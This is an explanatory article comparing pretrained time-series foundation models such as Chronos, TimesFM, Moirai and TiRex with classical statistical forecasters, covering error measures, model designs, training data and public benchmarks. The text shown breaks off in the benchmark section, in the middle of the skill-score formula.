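# Pretrained time-series models against classical statistical forecasters on retail, energy and air-quality data

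## Forecasting a series: the classical methods and the measures of error

Time-series forecasting is the prediction of a quantity recorded at regular intervals, such as a shop's daily sales of one product, the hourly load on a power grid or the level of nitrogen dioxide at a monitoring station. A supermarket chain may need forecasts for tens of thousands of products every week, and a grid operator for every substation. The classical approach is to fit a small statistical model to each series separately. Since 2023, foundation models have offered an alternative. A foundation model is a large neural network, pretrained on many series from many fields, that can forecast a new series from that series' history alone, without further training (zero-shot). Prominent examples are Chronos-Bolt from Amazon, TimesFM from Google, Moirai from Salesforce and TiRex from NXAI. Which approach forecasts better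 depends on the series and on how the test is designed.

Hyndman (2026) argues in *Evaluating time series foundation model claims* that the established gain from these networks is operational, because an organisation no longer has to build and maintain a separate model for every series. He does not think anyone has yet shown a general gain in accuracy. He advises prospective users to compare the networks with properly built classical methods on their own data, and to include the cost of running each. Following that advice takes some knowledge of what the classical methods do and what the usual error scores measure.

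### Horizons, seasons and rolling origins

A series is a list of values $y_1, \dots, y_T$ in time order. A model's context is the past values it receives, and the horizon $H$ is the number of future steps it has to forecast, such as 28 days of sales. The seasonal period $m$ is the number of steps after which a pattern repeats, such as 7 for daily sales or 24 for hourly load. Some series have several seasonal periods. Hourly load, for example, also has a weekly pattern that repeats every 168 steps. AutoETS and AutoARIMA, the two main classical methods, each work with a single period, so the analyst has to pick one.

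To test a method on past data, the tester chooses a point in the record, called the origin, gives the method only the values up to that point, and compares its forecast with the actual values over the next $H$ steps. In rolling-origin testing, the tester repeats this with later origins and averages the errors. The history may grow each time the origin moves (an expanding window) or keep a fixed length. *The cost of ensembling* (2025), a study of retail forecasting, uses the expanding window because it resembles business practice and makes the most of short series.

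A single origin is a much weaker test, since a heatwave or a public holiday in the test weeks affects every series at once. Large benchmarks still limit the number of origins. *fev-bench*, a collection of 100 forecasting tasks (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025), uses up to 20 origins for datasets with fewer than ten series but only one for datasets with more than 2,000. In that benchmark, the 30,490 series in the M5 data, each recording Walmart's daily sales of one product in one store, are therefore all tested on the same 28 days.

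### Seasonal naive and AutoETS

The seasonal naive method forecasts next Tuesday's sales as last Tuesday's. For the first $m$ steps, $\hat{y}_{T+h} = y_{T+h-m}$, where $m$ is the length of the season; beyond that, the method repeats the last observed cycle. It has no parameters to estimate, so there is no fitting step that can fail. But it cannot follow a trend, and if last Tuesday's sales were unusual, the forecast repeats them.

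Exponential smoothing replaces the single past value with running averages. It carries a level $\ell$ (where the series currently stands), a trend $b$ (the change per step) and $m$ seasonal terms $s$ (how far each day of the week, say, departs from the level), and it corrects all of them after every observation. Hyndman and Khandakar (2008), in *Automatic Time Series Forecasting*, write the additive version like this:

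$$\ell_t = \alpha (y_t - s_{t-m}) + (1-\alpha)(\ell_{t-1} + b_{t-1})$$

$$b_t = \beta^{*} (\ell_t - \ell_{t-1}) + (1-\beta^{*})\, b_{t-1}$$

$$s_t = \gamma (y_t - \ell_{t-1} - b_{t-1}) + (1-\gamma)\, s_{t-m}$$

The forecast $h$ steps ahead is the latest level, plus $h$ times the trend, plus the most recent seasonal term for that position in the cycle.

Each line is a weighted average of new data and the old estimate, and the smoothing parameters $\alpha$, $\beta^{*}$ and $\gamma$ set the weight on the new data. For example, suppose a product has a level of 100, no trend and a Saturday term of 10, and the shop sells 120 on Saturday. Subtracting the Saturday term leaves 110, so with $\alpha = 0.3$ the level moves to $0.3 \times 110 + 0.7 \times 100 = 103$. Sales were 20 above the old level, so with $\gamma = 0.2$ the Saturday term moves to $0.2 \times 20 + 0.8 \times 10 = 12$. The forecast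 for next Saturday, made that evening, is $103 + 12 = 115$. With no trend, $\alpha = 0$ and $\gamma = 1$, the formulas reduce to seasonal naive.

AutoETS automates the choice within the family. The letters stand for error, trend and seasonal. A trend can be absent, steady or damped (flattening out as the horizon lengthens), a seasonal pattern can be absent, additive or multiplicative (swinging more widely as the level rises), and the random error can be additive or multiplicative too. With multiplicative trends included, Hyndman and Khandakar count 30 models. For each series the algorithm fits every suitable form, estimating the smoothing parameters and the starting states together, and keeps the form with the lowest value of Akaike's information criterion:

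$$\text{AIC} = L^{*} + 2q$$

Here $L^{*}$ is a measure of misfit based on the likelihood, and $q$ is the number of smoothing parameters and free starting states. A form with more parameters is chosen only if it fits enough better to offset the penalty for them. The algorithm computes prediction intervals either from a formula or from the percentiles of many simulated futures. Multiplicative forms become unstable when the data contain zeros, so only the six fully additive models suit a product that sells nothing on some days or a solar plant that produces nothing at night.

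The penalty on parameters has a large effect on short histories. In *Foundation or Formula*, Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026) ran the classical methods with the default settings of StatsForecast, a widely used Python library. Those defaults use AICc, a stricter criterion that adds $2q(q+1)/(n-q-1)$ to the AIC of a model with $q$ parameters fitted to $n$ observations. For monthly data, the additive seasonal model with the fewest parameters has two smoothing parameters, a starting level and eleven free seasonal terms, so $q = 14$, against $q = 2$ for simple smoothing. With two years of data, the seasonal model must reduce the sum of squared one-step errors about nineteenfold to get a lower AICc than simple smoothing. With four years, a little over twofold is enough.

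Ebrahim and colleagues saw the consequence in series they generated with a known yearly pattern. With 24 months of data, AutoETS chose a seasonal model for 8.5% of the series from one generating process and for none from the other, and AutoARIMA never chose one. On a history that short, automatic seasonal methods usually choose a non-seasonal model, and they can then forecast much less accurately than seasonal naive, even though both AutoETS and AutoARIMA include it as a special case.

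### AutoARIMA

ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average) models forecast a series from the correlation between each value and the values just before it.

The model begins with differencing. It subtracts from each value the one a season earlier, or the one a step earlier, until the remainder fluctuates around a stable mean. It then predicts the differenced series $w_t$ from its own recent past:

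$$w_t = c + \phi_1 w_{t-1} + \dots + \phi_p w_{t-p} + \varepsilon_t + \theta_1 \varepsilon_{t-1} + \dots + \theta_q \varepsilon_{t-q}$$

The $\phi$ terms are the autoregressive part, a weighted sum of the last $p$ values. The $\theta$ terms are the moving-average part, a weighted sum of the last $q$ forecast errors $\varepsilon$. (This $q$ is not the parameter count in the AIC, which is also written $q$.) A seasonal model has similar terms at lags of $m$, $2m$ and so on, with orders $P$ and $Q$. Finally, the model undoes the differencing to return to the original units.

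Suppose a quarterly series is 10, 20, 30, 40 in its first year and 12, 22, 28, 44 in its second. The seasonal differences are 2, 2, −2 and 4. If the fitted model is a first-order autoregression on those differences, with coefficient 0.5 and no constant, the next predicted difference is $0.5 \times 4 = 2$. Adding it to the value a year earlier gives a forecast of $12 + 2 = 14$. The following predicted difference is $0.5 \times 2 = 1$, for a forecast of $22 + 1 = 23$. The predicted difference halves each quarter, so the forecasts approach those of seasonal naive.

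AutoARIMA chooses the orders of an ARIMA model automatically. Hyndman and Khandakar use statistical tests rather than the AIC to choose the amount of differencing, because likelihoods are not comparable between series differenced a different number of times, and because too much differencing harms the forecast and widens its intervals. One test checks whether the seasonal pattern shifts enough to require seasonal differencing, and a second, repeated if necessary, checks for a wandering level. The AIC then selects the other orders. Even with $p$ and $q$ no higher than 3 and the seasonal orders no higher than 1, there are 480 candidate models, so the algorithm fits four starting models, takes the best, and tries up to seventeen close variations of it, such as one more or one fewer autoregressive term. It moves to a variation whenever that lowers the AIC, and stops when none does. The search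 is quick but may miss the best model overall.

The ARIMA and exponential smoothing families overlap, but neither contains the other. Every linear exponential smoothing model has an ARIMA equivalent, but the multiplicative ones have none, and many ARIMA models have no exponential smoothing equivalent. In the M3 forecasting competition, exponential smoothing did better on the seasonal series and ARIMA on the annual ones. Hyndman has suggested that the larger choice of ARIMA models can make forecasts worse, because choosing among more candidates adds uncertainty.

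### Combinations, and what the classical methods cost

Since it is hard to know in advance which method suits a series, forecasters often average the forecasts of several. Measured by absolute error, the mean forecast is never worse than its members are on average, though it can be worse than the best of them. Suppose the outcome is 12 and two methods forecast 10 and 16. Their absolute errors are 2 and 4, an average of 3, but the mean forecast of 13 misses by only 1 because the two errors have opposite signs and partly cancel. When all the errors have the same sign, none of them cancel, and the mean forecast's absolute error equals the average of its members' absolute errors.

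In practice a combination often beats its best member too, at least over many series, because the best method changes from series to series. Makridakis and Winkler (1983), in *Averages of Forecasts*, found that as they averaged more methods, accuracy improved and the choice of methods mattered less. It has proved hard to improve on the plain mean with more refined weighting schemes. The review *Forecast combinations* (2022) attributes this partly to estimation error, which equal weights avoid because they don't have to be estimated.

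Recent results for combining forecasts are more mixed. Shchur and colleagues compared a combination of statistical models with three single models, AutoARIMA, AutoETS and AutoTheta. (Theta is in effect simple exponential smoothing with a drift, applied after removing the seasonal pattern.) Relative to seasonal naive, the combination reduced the error of point forecasts by 16.4%, against 11.6% for AutoARIMA, 11.0% for AutoTheta and 2.3% for AutoETS. For probabilistic forecasts, its reduction of 20.7% was about the same as AutoARIMA's 21.3%. Ebrahim and colleagues predicted in writing beforehand that their combination would beat every member, but it lost to AutoARIMA. One of its three members, Theta, had failed badly on series whose seasonal pattern drifts, and a plain mean gives a failing member the same weight as the others.

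Computing time also matters when choosing a method. StatsForecast fits one model per series, and Sprangers, Mergenthaler Canseco and colleagues (2026), in *The Nixtlaverse*, found that its computing time grows roughly in proportion to the number of series. Shchur and colleagues report median times for 100 series of 3.5 seconds for AutoETS, 20 for AutoARIMA and 147 for the combination on a machine with 16 processor cores, and 0.3 seconds for Chronos-Bolt on a single graphics card. At those rates, one round of forecasts for the 30,490 M5 series would take AutoETS under twenty minutes, AutoARIMA about an hour and three quarters, the combination more than twelve hours and Chronos-Bolt a minute and a half. To limit the computing time of the classical methods, Shchur and colleagues gave them at most the last 1,000 steps of each series, about six weeks of hourly load, and no seasonal period above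 200.

### Scoring a point forecast

An average error in kilowatt-hours cannot go into the same table as one in boxes of cereal. Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, proposed dividing the error by that of a naive forecast on the series' own history, which gives the mean absolute scaled error, or MASE. They used the one-step naive forecast, which repeats the latest value. Recent comparisons of seasonal data generally use the seasonal one:

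$$S = \frac{|y_{m+1} - y_1| + |y_{m+2} - y_2| + \dots + |y_T - y_{T-m}|}{T-m}$$

$$\text{MASE} = \frac{|e_1| + |e_2| + \dots + |e_H|}{H \times S}$$

The scale $S$ is the mean absolute error of the seasonal naive forecast over the history, and $e_h$ is the outcome minus the method's forecast at step $h$ of the test period. The MASE is the method's mean absolute error over the test period divided by $S$, and lower values are better.

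The quarterly history from the ARIMA example, with $m = 4$, serves here too. The absolute seasonal differences are 2, 2, 2 and 4, so the scale is $10/4 = 2.5$. Suppose the next four outcomes are 13, 25, 30 and 43, and compare seasonal naive with some other model:

| Quarter | Outcome | Seasonal naive | Error | Other model | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 12 | 1 | 13 | 0 |
| 2 | 25 | 22 | 3 | 23 | 2 |
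| 3 | 30 | 28 | 2 | 29 | 1 |
| 4 | 43 | 44 | 1 | 46 | 3 |
| Mean absolute error | | | 1.75 | | 1.50 |
| MASE | | | 0.70 | | 0.60 |

The ratio of the two scores is $0.60/0.70 = 0.86$, so the other model's error is about 14% lower.

MASE takes its scale from the past and its errors from the test period, so seasonal naive need not score 1. *Horizon-resolved Forecastability of Time Series via Auto Mutual Information* (2026) explains this for monthly data. On this series seasonal naive scores 0.70, because the test year was calmer than the history, and a model with a MASE of 0.80 would lose to it despite scoring below 1. A model can also score above 1 and beat seasonal naive. Had all four outcomes been 4 units higher, the other model would have scored 1.60 and seasonal naive 2.10.

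The ratio of two methods' scores on the same series is safer to interpret than either score, because the scale cancels. It is also safer to compare across studies, since a different choice of $m$ changes the scale and with it every MASE. The scale is less reliable when the history is short. With 24 monthly values it is based on only twelve differences, and on one of the seasonal processes that Ebrahim and colleagues simulated it varied from series to series by about a third of its mean, against 9% with 200 values. If the history barely changes from one season to the next, as with a product that almost never sells, the scale approaches zero and the MASE becomes very large. The forecast that minimises absolute error is the median of the possible outcomes, which is zero when most days have no sales.

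### Scoring a range of outcomes

A shop deciding how much to stock needs to know how high demand might go, and a single number cannot tell it. Most of the newer models, and the classical ones through their intervals, therefore forecast quantiles. The 0.9 quantile is the value that the outcome should stay below nine times in ten. The standard score for such a forecast is the quantile loss, also called pinball loss. For quantile level $\tau$ it is:

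$$\rho_\tau(y, \hat{y}) = \max\{\tau\,(y - \hat{y}),\ (1-\tau)(\hat{y} - y)\}$$

At the 0.9 level, the loss per unit is nine times as large when the outcome is above the forecast as when it is below. In the example's second quarter the outcome was 25, so a 0.9 quantile of 28 would incur a loss of $0.1 \times 3 = 0.3$, and one of 22 a loss of $0.9 \times 3 = 2.7$. With these weights, a forecaster minimizes expected loss by reporting the 0.9 quantile they believe to be true. At the true quantile, raising the forecast by a small amount adds 0.1 per unit to the loss in the nine cases out of ten where the outcome falls below it and saves 0.9 per unit in the tenth, so the two effects cancel on average.

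Comparisons usually score the nine quantile levels from 0.1 to 0.9 and divide the loss by the same scale as the MASE. Shchur and colleagues double the loss, so that at the median it equals the absolute error, but Ebrahim and colleagues do not. Their raw scores are therefore on different scales, and here too results should be compared across papers through the ratio between methods.

Coverage is a simpler check on the same forecasts. The 0.1 and 0.9 quantiles enclose an 80% interval, which should contain about 80% of outcomes over many forecasts. If it contains only 60%, the forecaster is overconfident, and a shop relying on the upper limit will run out of stock more often than it planned. Very wide intervals easily achieve high coverage, so coverage should be read alongside interval width or the quantile loss, which rises when the quantiles are too far apart. Average coverage can also hide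 large differences between settings. In the simulations of Ebrahim and colleagues, the 80% intervals of TimesFM-3, Google's 2026 model, covered about 81% of outcomes overall, but between 58% and 92% in individual combinations of process and series length.

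## How Chronos-Bolt, TimesFM, Moirai and TiRex forecast an unseen series

Classical methods estimate their parameters separately for each series. The developers of a foundation model instead train its weights in advance on millions of series and publish them, so forecasting a new series is a fixed calculation on its past values.

### One series, step by step

TiRex (Auer, Podest and colleagues, 2025) is a convenient example because its network has few special parts. Suppose a shop has 704 days of sales for one product, averaging 100 a day with a standard deviation of 20, and wants a forecast for the next 28 days.

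The model first scales the history by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. If the mean is 100 sales and the standard deviation is 20, a Saturday with 140 sales becomes $(140 - 100)/20 = 2$. Scaling puts data from a bakery and a power station in a similar range, so the model can use the same weights for both.

Next, the model cuts the 704 values into 22 patches of 32 days. A small neural block turns each patch, along with daily flags for missing values, into one vector. The later layers then process 22 items instead of 704, which greatly reduces computation. If one patch starts on a Monday, the next starts on a Friday, so the network has to recover the weekly cycle from the sales figures.

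The vectors then pass through a stack of layers that combine information across patches. Most of TiRex's competitors are transformers, which use attention. For each patch, an attention layer computes a weight for every patch it may use, then takes the weighted sum of their contents. TiRex instead uses xLSTM, a modern form of recurrent network, which goes through the patches in order and updates a fixed-size memory after each one.

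An output block uses the last patch to produce nine quantiles, from 0.1 to 0.9, for each of the next 32 days. The shop keeps the forecasts for the first 28 days. Reversing the scaling turns a 0.9 quantile of 1.5 into $100 + 1.5 \times 20 = 130$ sales.

In training, the network forecasts the next patch after every patch of a series, and the developers adjust the weights to lower the quantile loss. A window of 2,048 steps, the length Auer and colleagues used, therefore provides about sixty forecasts to learn from. Because the true quantiles minimise that loss, a well-trained network outputs roughly the spread of outcomes that followed similar histories in its training data. Its forecast for a new series is good to the extent that similar histories there are followed by the same spread.

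### Horizons longer than one patch

A grid operator who wants a week of hourly load needs 168 values, which take six patches of 32. Models usually forecast one patch, append its median to the history, and forecast the next. Auer and colleagues point out that this discards the first patch's uncertainty, because the network treats the appended median as an observation. They show a noisy series on which the intervals of Chronos-Bolt and TimesFM 2.0 collapse at long horizons. They chose that example to favour their own model, but the mechanism would affect any model that extends its forecasts this way.

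TiRex adds empty patches for the future and marks them as missing, so that its memory carries both the forecast and the uncertainty forward. To prepare it for this, Auer and colleagues blanked out runs of consecutive patches during training, a technique they call contiguous patch masking. Moirai 2.0, Salesforce's model of November 2025, still appends its forecasts to the input, but it appends all nine quantiles. It treats each quantile as a separate possible history, forecasts nine quantiles from each, and reduces the resulting 81 candidates to nine. Other developers have made the output longer. The first TimesFM took in patches of 32 steps and output 128 steps at a time, so a 512-step forecast needed four rounds instead of the sixteen that 32-step outputs would have needed.

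### How the four families differ

In *Chronos*, Ansari, Stella and colleagues (2024) tested whether an ordinary language model could forecast if it read numbers as words. This original Chronos model, from Amazon, had no patches or quantile outputs. The model divided each series by its mean absolute value and rounded the results to about 4,100 evenly spaced levels between −15 and 15. Each level became a token, the unit of text that a language model reads and predicts. For a product that sells 100 a day on average, neighbouring tokens are about 0.7 sales apart, and no forecast can exceed 1,500, which is a handicap on series with a strong trend. Dividing by the mean keeps zero at zero, which is useful for days without sales and for solar output at night.

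Ansari, Stella and colleagues trained T5, an existing language-model architecture, from scratch on these tokens, in sizes from 20 to 710 million parameters and with a context of 512 values. To forecast, the model draws the next token at random from its predicted probabilities, appends it and repeats. They computed quantiles from 20 forecasts generated this way.

Chronos-Bolt keeps T5's encoder, which processes the history, and its decoder, which produces the forecast, but drops the tokens and the sampling. It takes up to 2,048 past values, grouped into patches, and outputs nine quantiles for each of the next 64 steps at once. Its largest version has about 200 million parameters. Forecasts longer than 64 steps use the appending procedure, but 28 days of sales or 48 hours of load fit in a single pass. Forecasting in a single pass is the main reason it can forecast 100 series in a fraction of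 a second.

TimesFM is Google's decoder-only transformer, the design of most chatbots, in which each patch can use only the patches before it. The first version had 200 million parameters and was trained on 100 billion real-world values, according to Google Research's *A decoder-only foundation model for time-series forecasting*. According to Google Research's model card, *TimesFM*, that version took a context of up to 512 values and an optional frequency indicator, and it produced only point forecasts. Version 2.0 has 500 million parameters and a context of 2,048 values.

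Moirai 1.0 from Salesforce is a masked encoder that cuts series into patches of several sizes. During training, the developers hide the end of a series and the network fills it in, using all the visible patches at once. The model outputs a mixture of probability distributions, from which the user typically draws 100 samples per step. The largest version has 311 million parameters. Salesforce trained the family on LOTSA (the Large-scale Open Time Series Archive), which it assembled from public datasets and counted at 27 billion observations.

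Moirai 2.0 (Liu, Aksu and colleagues, 2025) has only 11.4 million parameters. It replaces a masked encoder, which learns from a single forecast per training example, with a decoder-only network, which learns from one at every patch. Liu and colleagues also switched to a single patch size and quantile outputs, and trained on a new corpus. In their step-by-step comparison, the decoder reduced the MASE relative to seasonal naive from 0.946 to 0.929, the new corpus reduced it to 0.850, the quantile loss to 0.744, and all the later changes together to 0.728. On that measure, the training data and the loss function mattered much more than the architecture, although the paper credits most of the improvement to the decoder and to the procedure with 81 candidates. They also trained versions about 8 and 30 times as large, and both did slightly worse.

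TiRex is a recurrent network with 35 million parameters. Auer and colleagues chose this design because they consider it better than attention at tracking a changing state, which matters over long horizons. They also altered the training series at random to widen the range of patterns. They added an artificial trend to the scale of some series, capped some at a threshold (much as a stockout caps sales), and added regular spikes to a few.

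### The training data

Public time series are scarce compared with text. The 28 datasets behind Chronos contain about 890,000 series with 84 billion observations, from energy, transport, healthcare, retail, web traffic, weather and finance. To get more training data, Ansari, Stella and colleagues generated 10 million mixtures, each a randomly weighted average of up to three scaled series from different datasets. They also simulated a million series by combining trends, smooth fluctuations and periodic patterns at random. In training, they drew nine mixtures for every simulated series.

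Other models have reused both the method and the data. Auer and colleagues trained TiRex on 47.5 million samples from the Chronos datasets (with mixing), simulated series and part of GIFT-Eval Pretrain, a subset of LOTSA. The Moirai 2.0 corpus has 36 million series with about 295 billion observations. Thirty million are mixtures made from Chronos data, but GIFT-Eval Pretrain supplies 230 billion of the observations. Salesforce added 2.15 million daily series from its own computer systems. Because the four families' training data overlap, agreement among them is weaker evidence of generality than agreement among models trained on separate corpora would be.

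Corpus sizes are also hard to compare. GIFT-Eval Pretrain, with 230 billion observations, appears larger than LOTSA, the corpus it comes from. Liu and colleagues say this is because the LOTSA figure counts all the variables recorded at one moment as one observation, while theirs counts each variable separately.

### The models of late 2026

Every family except Moirai has a newer version that can forecast several series together. *Chronos-2* (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of how such a model works. The model, which appeared in October 2025, is an encoder-only transformer with 120 million parameters. It takes up to 8,192 past values, in patches of 16, and forecasts up to 1,024 steps in one pass. For each step it predicts 21 quantiles, including 0.01 and 0.99.

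Its layers alternate between attention along time within each series, as in the older models, and group attention across related series at the same time step. Group attention lets the forecast for one product draw on another product or on a covariate such as a promotion calendar. The user decides which series form a group. If a covariate's future values are known, as with holidays, the user enters them for the forecast period, and the model forecasts only the remaining values.

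Real collections of related series are even rarer, so Amazon simulated most of the data from which Chronos-2 learned relationships between series. The training data included 12 million simulated groups of linked series, some moving together and some following one another with a delay. It also included about 50 million series from real data and 10 million simulated single series. Some of the simulated single series came from random autoregressive and exponential smoothing models, the same kinds of process that AutoARIMA and AutoETS assume.

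*TiRex-2* (Podest, Pichler and colleagues, July 2026) kept the recurrent network and added attention across series. The model uses 38.4 million parameters for single series and another 44.1 million, for the attention, only for groups. When a new patch of data arrives, the model updates its memory with a constant amount of computation, while a transformer's computation per update grows with the length of the history. This is useful for sensors and meters that report continuously.

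Podest and colleagues also addressed a scaling problem that affects promotion calendars. If a yes-or-no covariate is "yes" on a share $p$ of days, ordinary scaling puts its two values $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ standard deviations apart. For a promotion on 1% of days, the gap is about ten standard deviations, and it widens as promotions get rarer. TiRex-2 avoids this by leaving such covariates as zeros and ones.

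Google's TimesFM-2.5 (September 2025) went back to 200 million parameters, lengthened the context to about 16,000 values, added an optional component for quantiles and dropped the frequency indicator. Google released its successor on 31 August 2026. According to Google Research's *TimesFM-3*, the new model has about 330 million parameters, forecasts several series in a single pass and was trained on more than a trillion real and simulated values. That is over ten times as much data as the first version had. The new model's card, Google Research's *TimesFM 3.0 (PyTorch)*, lists its training sources as GIFT-Eval Pretrain without the datasets that overlap with fev-bench, Wikipedia page views up to November 2023, Google search trends up to the end of 2022, and simulated and altered series. The card's architecture entry includes "CPM", the abbreviation for TiRex's contiguous patch masking, so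 Google has apparently adopted that technique.

| Model | Network | Parameters | Covariates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos (2024) | Encoder–decoder transformer on tokens | 20–710 million | No |
| Chronos-Bolt (2024) | Encoder–decoder transformer | Up to about 200 million | No |
| TimesFM 1.0 (2024) | Decoder-only transformer | 200 million | No |
| Moirai 1.0 (2024) | Masked-encoder transformer | Up to 311 million | Yes |
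| TiRex (2025) | Recurrent (xLSTM) | 35 million | No |
| TimesFM-2.5 (2025) | Decoder-only transformer | 200 million | Through a separate regression |
| Chronos-2 (2025) | Encoder-only transformer with group attention | 120 million | Yes |
| Moirai 2.0 (2025) | Decoder-only transformer | 11.4 million | No |
| TiRex-2 (2026) | Recurrent, with attention across series | 38.4 million, or 82.5 million for groups | Yes |
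| TimesFM-3 (2026) | Transformer with attention across series | 330 million | Yes |

Salesforce removed covariates from Moirai 2.0, while the others moved toward using them. Liu and colleagues made the change because they had seen little benefit from covariates, and they suspect that good training data with covariates was too scarce.

Newer models have appeared alongside these four families. The Forecasting Company's *Introducing t0-beta* (2026) presents a model with 256 million parameters and lists one from the monitoring company Datadog with 2.45 billion. Mistral's *Introducing Timestral* (October 2026) describes four models of 5 to 209 million parameters that all accept covariates, and reports that the largest ranks ahead of TimesFM-3 on the main public benchmarks.

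The models' licences differ more than their designs. Amazon releases the Chronos models under Apache 2.0, which permits commercial use. Google also used Apache 2.0 for TimesFM up to version 2.5, but it restricts the TimesFM-3 weights to non-commercial, non-production use (Google Research, *TimesFM*). A supermarket chain can test TimesFM-3 but cannot use it to run its ordering. Salesforce's licence for the Moirai weights also excludes commercial use, and NXAI released TiRex under its own community licence.

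### What each side has to work with

For one product's daily sales with a trend, the analyst sets the seasonal period, and AutoETS estimates about a dozen parameters and starting values from that product's history alone.

A pretrained model has learned from hundreds of thousands of real series, but in its basic form it receives only a list of numbers from the user. Ansari, Stella and colleagues deliberately left the date and the frequency out of Chronos, so the model would give the same forecast for 24 monthly values as for 24 hourly ones if the numbers were the same. It has to work out from the numbers whether the cycle has 7, 12 or 24 steps, which is easy with a long history. With two years of monthly data, the model sees each calendar month only twice, so the analyst's knowledge that the period is 12 helps a good deal, though AutoETS with default settings often makes no use of it on a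 history that short.

Context length also limits forecasts of hourly data. The 512 values accepted by the first Chronos and TimesFM cover three weeks of hourly load, and 2,048 values cover twelve. Chronos-2's 8,192 values cover slightly less than a year (8,760 hours). TimesFM-3 accepts 15,360 values, or 21 months, so its context can include the same season of the previous year. A univariate model with a shorter context cannot infer from the load that last January was colder than last October. A temperature covariate can supply some of the missing information.

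### Whether patterns transfer from one field to another

The pseudonymous forecaster shako, who has worked at the Federal Reserve, Amazon and Stripe, rejects general forecasting models in *Against Time Series Foundation Models* (2026), but first explains the case for them. The argument is that daily, weekly and yearly cycles govern much of human activity and the weather, and that trends and sudden shifts in level occur everywhere. A network trained on millions of series with these patterns should therefore recognise them in a new one, even from a short history.

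The strongest advocates of these models are their developers. Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, who developed Chronos-2, conclude that a model can learn "the fundamental grammar of temporal variation" from simulated data and apply it to real systems. In one test, they used Chronos-2 to forecast river flow in 1,582 German catchments, a kind of data it had not trained on. On an efficiency measure where 1 is perfect, its median score was 0.15 from past flow alone and 0.68 with rainfall and other weather as covariates, so the model had inferred from the context how flow responds to rain. A specialised neural ensemble trained on all the catchments scored 0.90, and Chronos-2 matched it only after further training on the same data. The results support some transfer, but the model still had much to learn from river data.

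Their test on 110 components of German consumer prices is more relevant to the comparison with classical methods. Chronos-2 was about as accurate as AutoARIMA and AutoETS when it forecast each component separately, and more accurate when it forecast related components together. In this case, the gain over classical methods came from the related components, not from patterns learned in other fields.

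Developers use simulated series because real ones are scarce and a generator can produce combinations of trend and season that no public dataset contains. The evidence favours training on both real and simulated series. *RMISC* (2026) introduces a large corpus of real multivariate data and reports that training on it, together with real single series and simulated groups of series, gave more robust zero-shot forecasts than training on the usual corpora.

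shako's objection is that the benchmarks and the training sets contain series that someone thought worth collecting, cleaning and forecasting. On this view, a network trained on them has learned the habits of well-behaved series, and success on more of the same is no evidence of a universal skill. shako also argues that the modest margin over simple baselines means there is little structure left to learn. As evidence, shako cites a 2023 study in which a model with a single linear layer beat several transformers on standard long-horizon benchmarks. But those transformers learned from one dataset at a time, so the study is evidence about how much structure the benchmarks contain and not about transfer. If series have only a little structure in common, a pretrained model could learn it well and still win by a small margin.

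*Foundations without Fundamentals* (Stein, 2026) provides more direct evidence against generality. Stein tested Chronos-2, Moirai and Datadog's Toto on artificial series that should be trivial to forecast, such as steady trends, repeating cycles and series with covariates that move ahead of the target. The models often forecast them poorly. Training Chronos-2 further on one kind of pattern improved its forecasts of that pattern but worsened its forecasts of others. The models neglected leading covariates in real sensor data too. Amazon's simulated training series include trends, cycles and delayed relationships, so a lack of examples is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

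A model that receives only past values must also give the same forecast for any two series with the same past, even if their causes differ. If a product's sales fall to zero and stay there, the chain may have dropped the product, or the shop may be closed for renovation. shako uses the fall to zero as an example of a pattern that does transfer, because a heart rate or an asset price that reaches zero usually stays there. In retail, the shop often reopens. Ansari, Shchur and colleagues show a case in which Chronos-2, given only the sales history, produced very wide intervals around the closure. With a covariate that recorded whether the store was open, it forecast zero until the reopening date and normal sales afterwards. AutoETS has no information about causes either, but it estimates its parameters from that shop's history alone, so unrelated series cannot distort them.

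The mix of fields in the corpus therefore matters. Moirai 2.0 ranks well among pretrained models in most fields but not on nature data, and Liu and colleagues suspect that their corpus contains too few natural and environmental series, which include air-quality data.

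## Pooled public benchmarks and the strength of their classical baselines

Most claims that foundation models forecast better than classical methods rest on public benchmarks, which are fixed collections of forecasting tasks with common scoring rules. Each task combines a dataset, a frequency and a horizon, such as 28 days of sales for every series in M5. The maintainers publish a ranking of models by their average error over all the tasks, so the ranking depends on which tasks they include, how they run the classical methods and how they average the errors.

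### Three collections of tasks

When Ansari, Stella and colleagues introduced Chronos in 2024, they tested its zero-shot forecasts on 27 datasets. Fifteen of these are monthly, quarterly or yearly, and many come from older forecasting competitions. The longest horizon is 56 steps. The classical baselines include AutoARIMA, AutoTheta and seasonal naive. The pooled score divides a model's quantile loss on each dataset by seasonal naive's, then averages the ratios. AutoARIMA scores 0.74, TimesFM 2.0 scores 0.71, Chronos-Bolt and Moirai 1.1 both score 0.62, and TiRex scores 0.59, which is 20% below AutoARIMA. For point forecasts, measured by MASE, TiRex's lead over AutoARIMA is 10% (0.78 against 0.87).

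Salesforce published GIFT-Eval later in 2024. It has 97 tasks because Salesforce tests most of the high-frequency datasets at three horizons, which gives a few sources a lot of weight. One year of output from 137 solar plants supplies eight tasks, and records from two electricity transformers supply sixteen. Only four tasks concern retail: store sales at two frequencies, restaurant visitors and car parts. The benchmark omits M5, the Rossmann drugstore sales and the Favorita grocery sales. Its classical baselines include AutoARIMA, AutoETS, AutoTheta and seasonal naive.

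For fev-bench, Shchur and colleagues selected tasks by field of application and gave each dataset one realistic horizon, such as 168 hours for electricity load. Its 100 tasks come from 96 datasets, 40 of which had rarely or never been used to test pretrained models. However, each frequency of a source counts as a separate dataset, so M5 appears three times, as daily, weekly and monthly sales. The 20 retail tasks come from only eight sources, and both air-quality tasks use measurements from one Italian city. Forty-six tasks include covariates, among them the promotion and price data for M5 and Rossmann that earlier collections had dropped.

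| Benchmark | Tasks | Retail | Energy | of which solar | Air quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos test sets | 27 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| GIFT-Eval | 97 | 4 | 32 | 8 | 4 |
| fev-bench | 100 | 20 | 26 | 4 | 2 |

fev-bench also has the strongest set of classical baselines. Besides AutoARIMA, AutoETS, AutoTheta and seasonal naive, it includes a statistical ensemble that Fotios Petropoulos and Ivan Svetunkov designed. Their combination finished sixth in the M4 forecasting competition of 2018.

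### Win rate and skill score

Shchur and colleagues pool the results in two ways. The skill score measures how far a model reduces seasonal naive's error on average:

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \left( \frac{E_1}{B_1} \times \frac{E_2}{B_2} \times \dots \times \frac{E_R}{B_R} \right)^{1/R}$$

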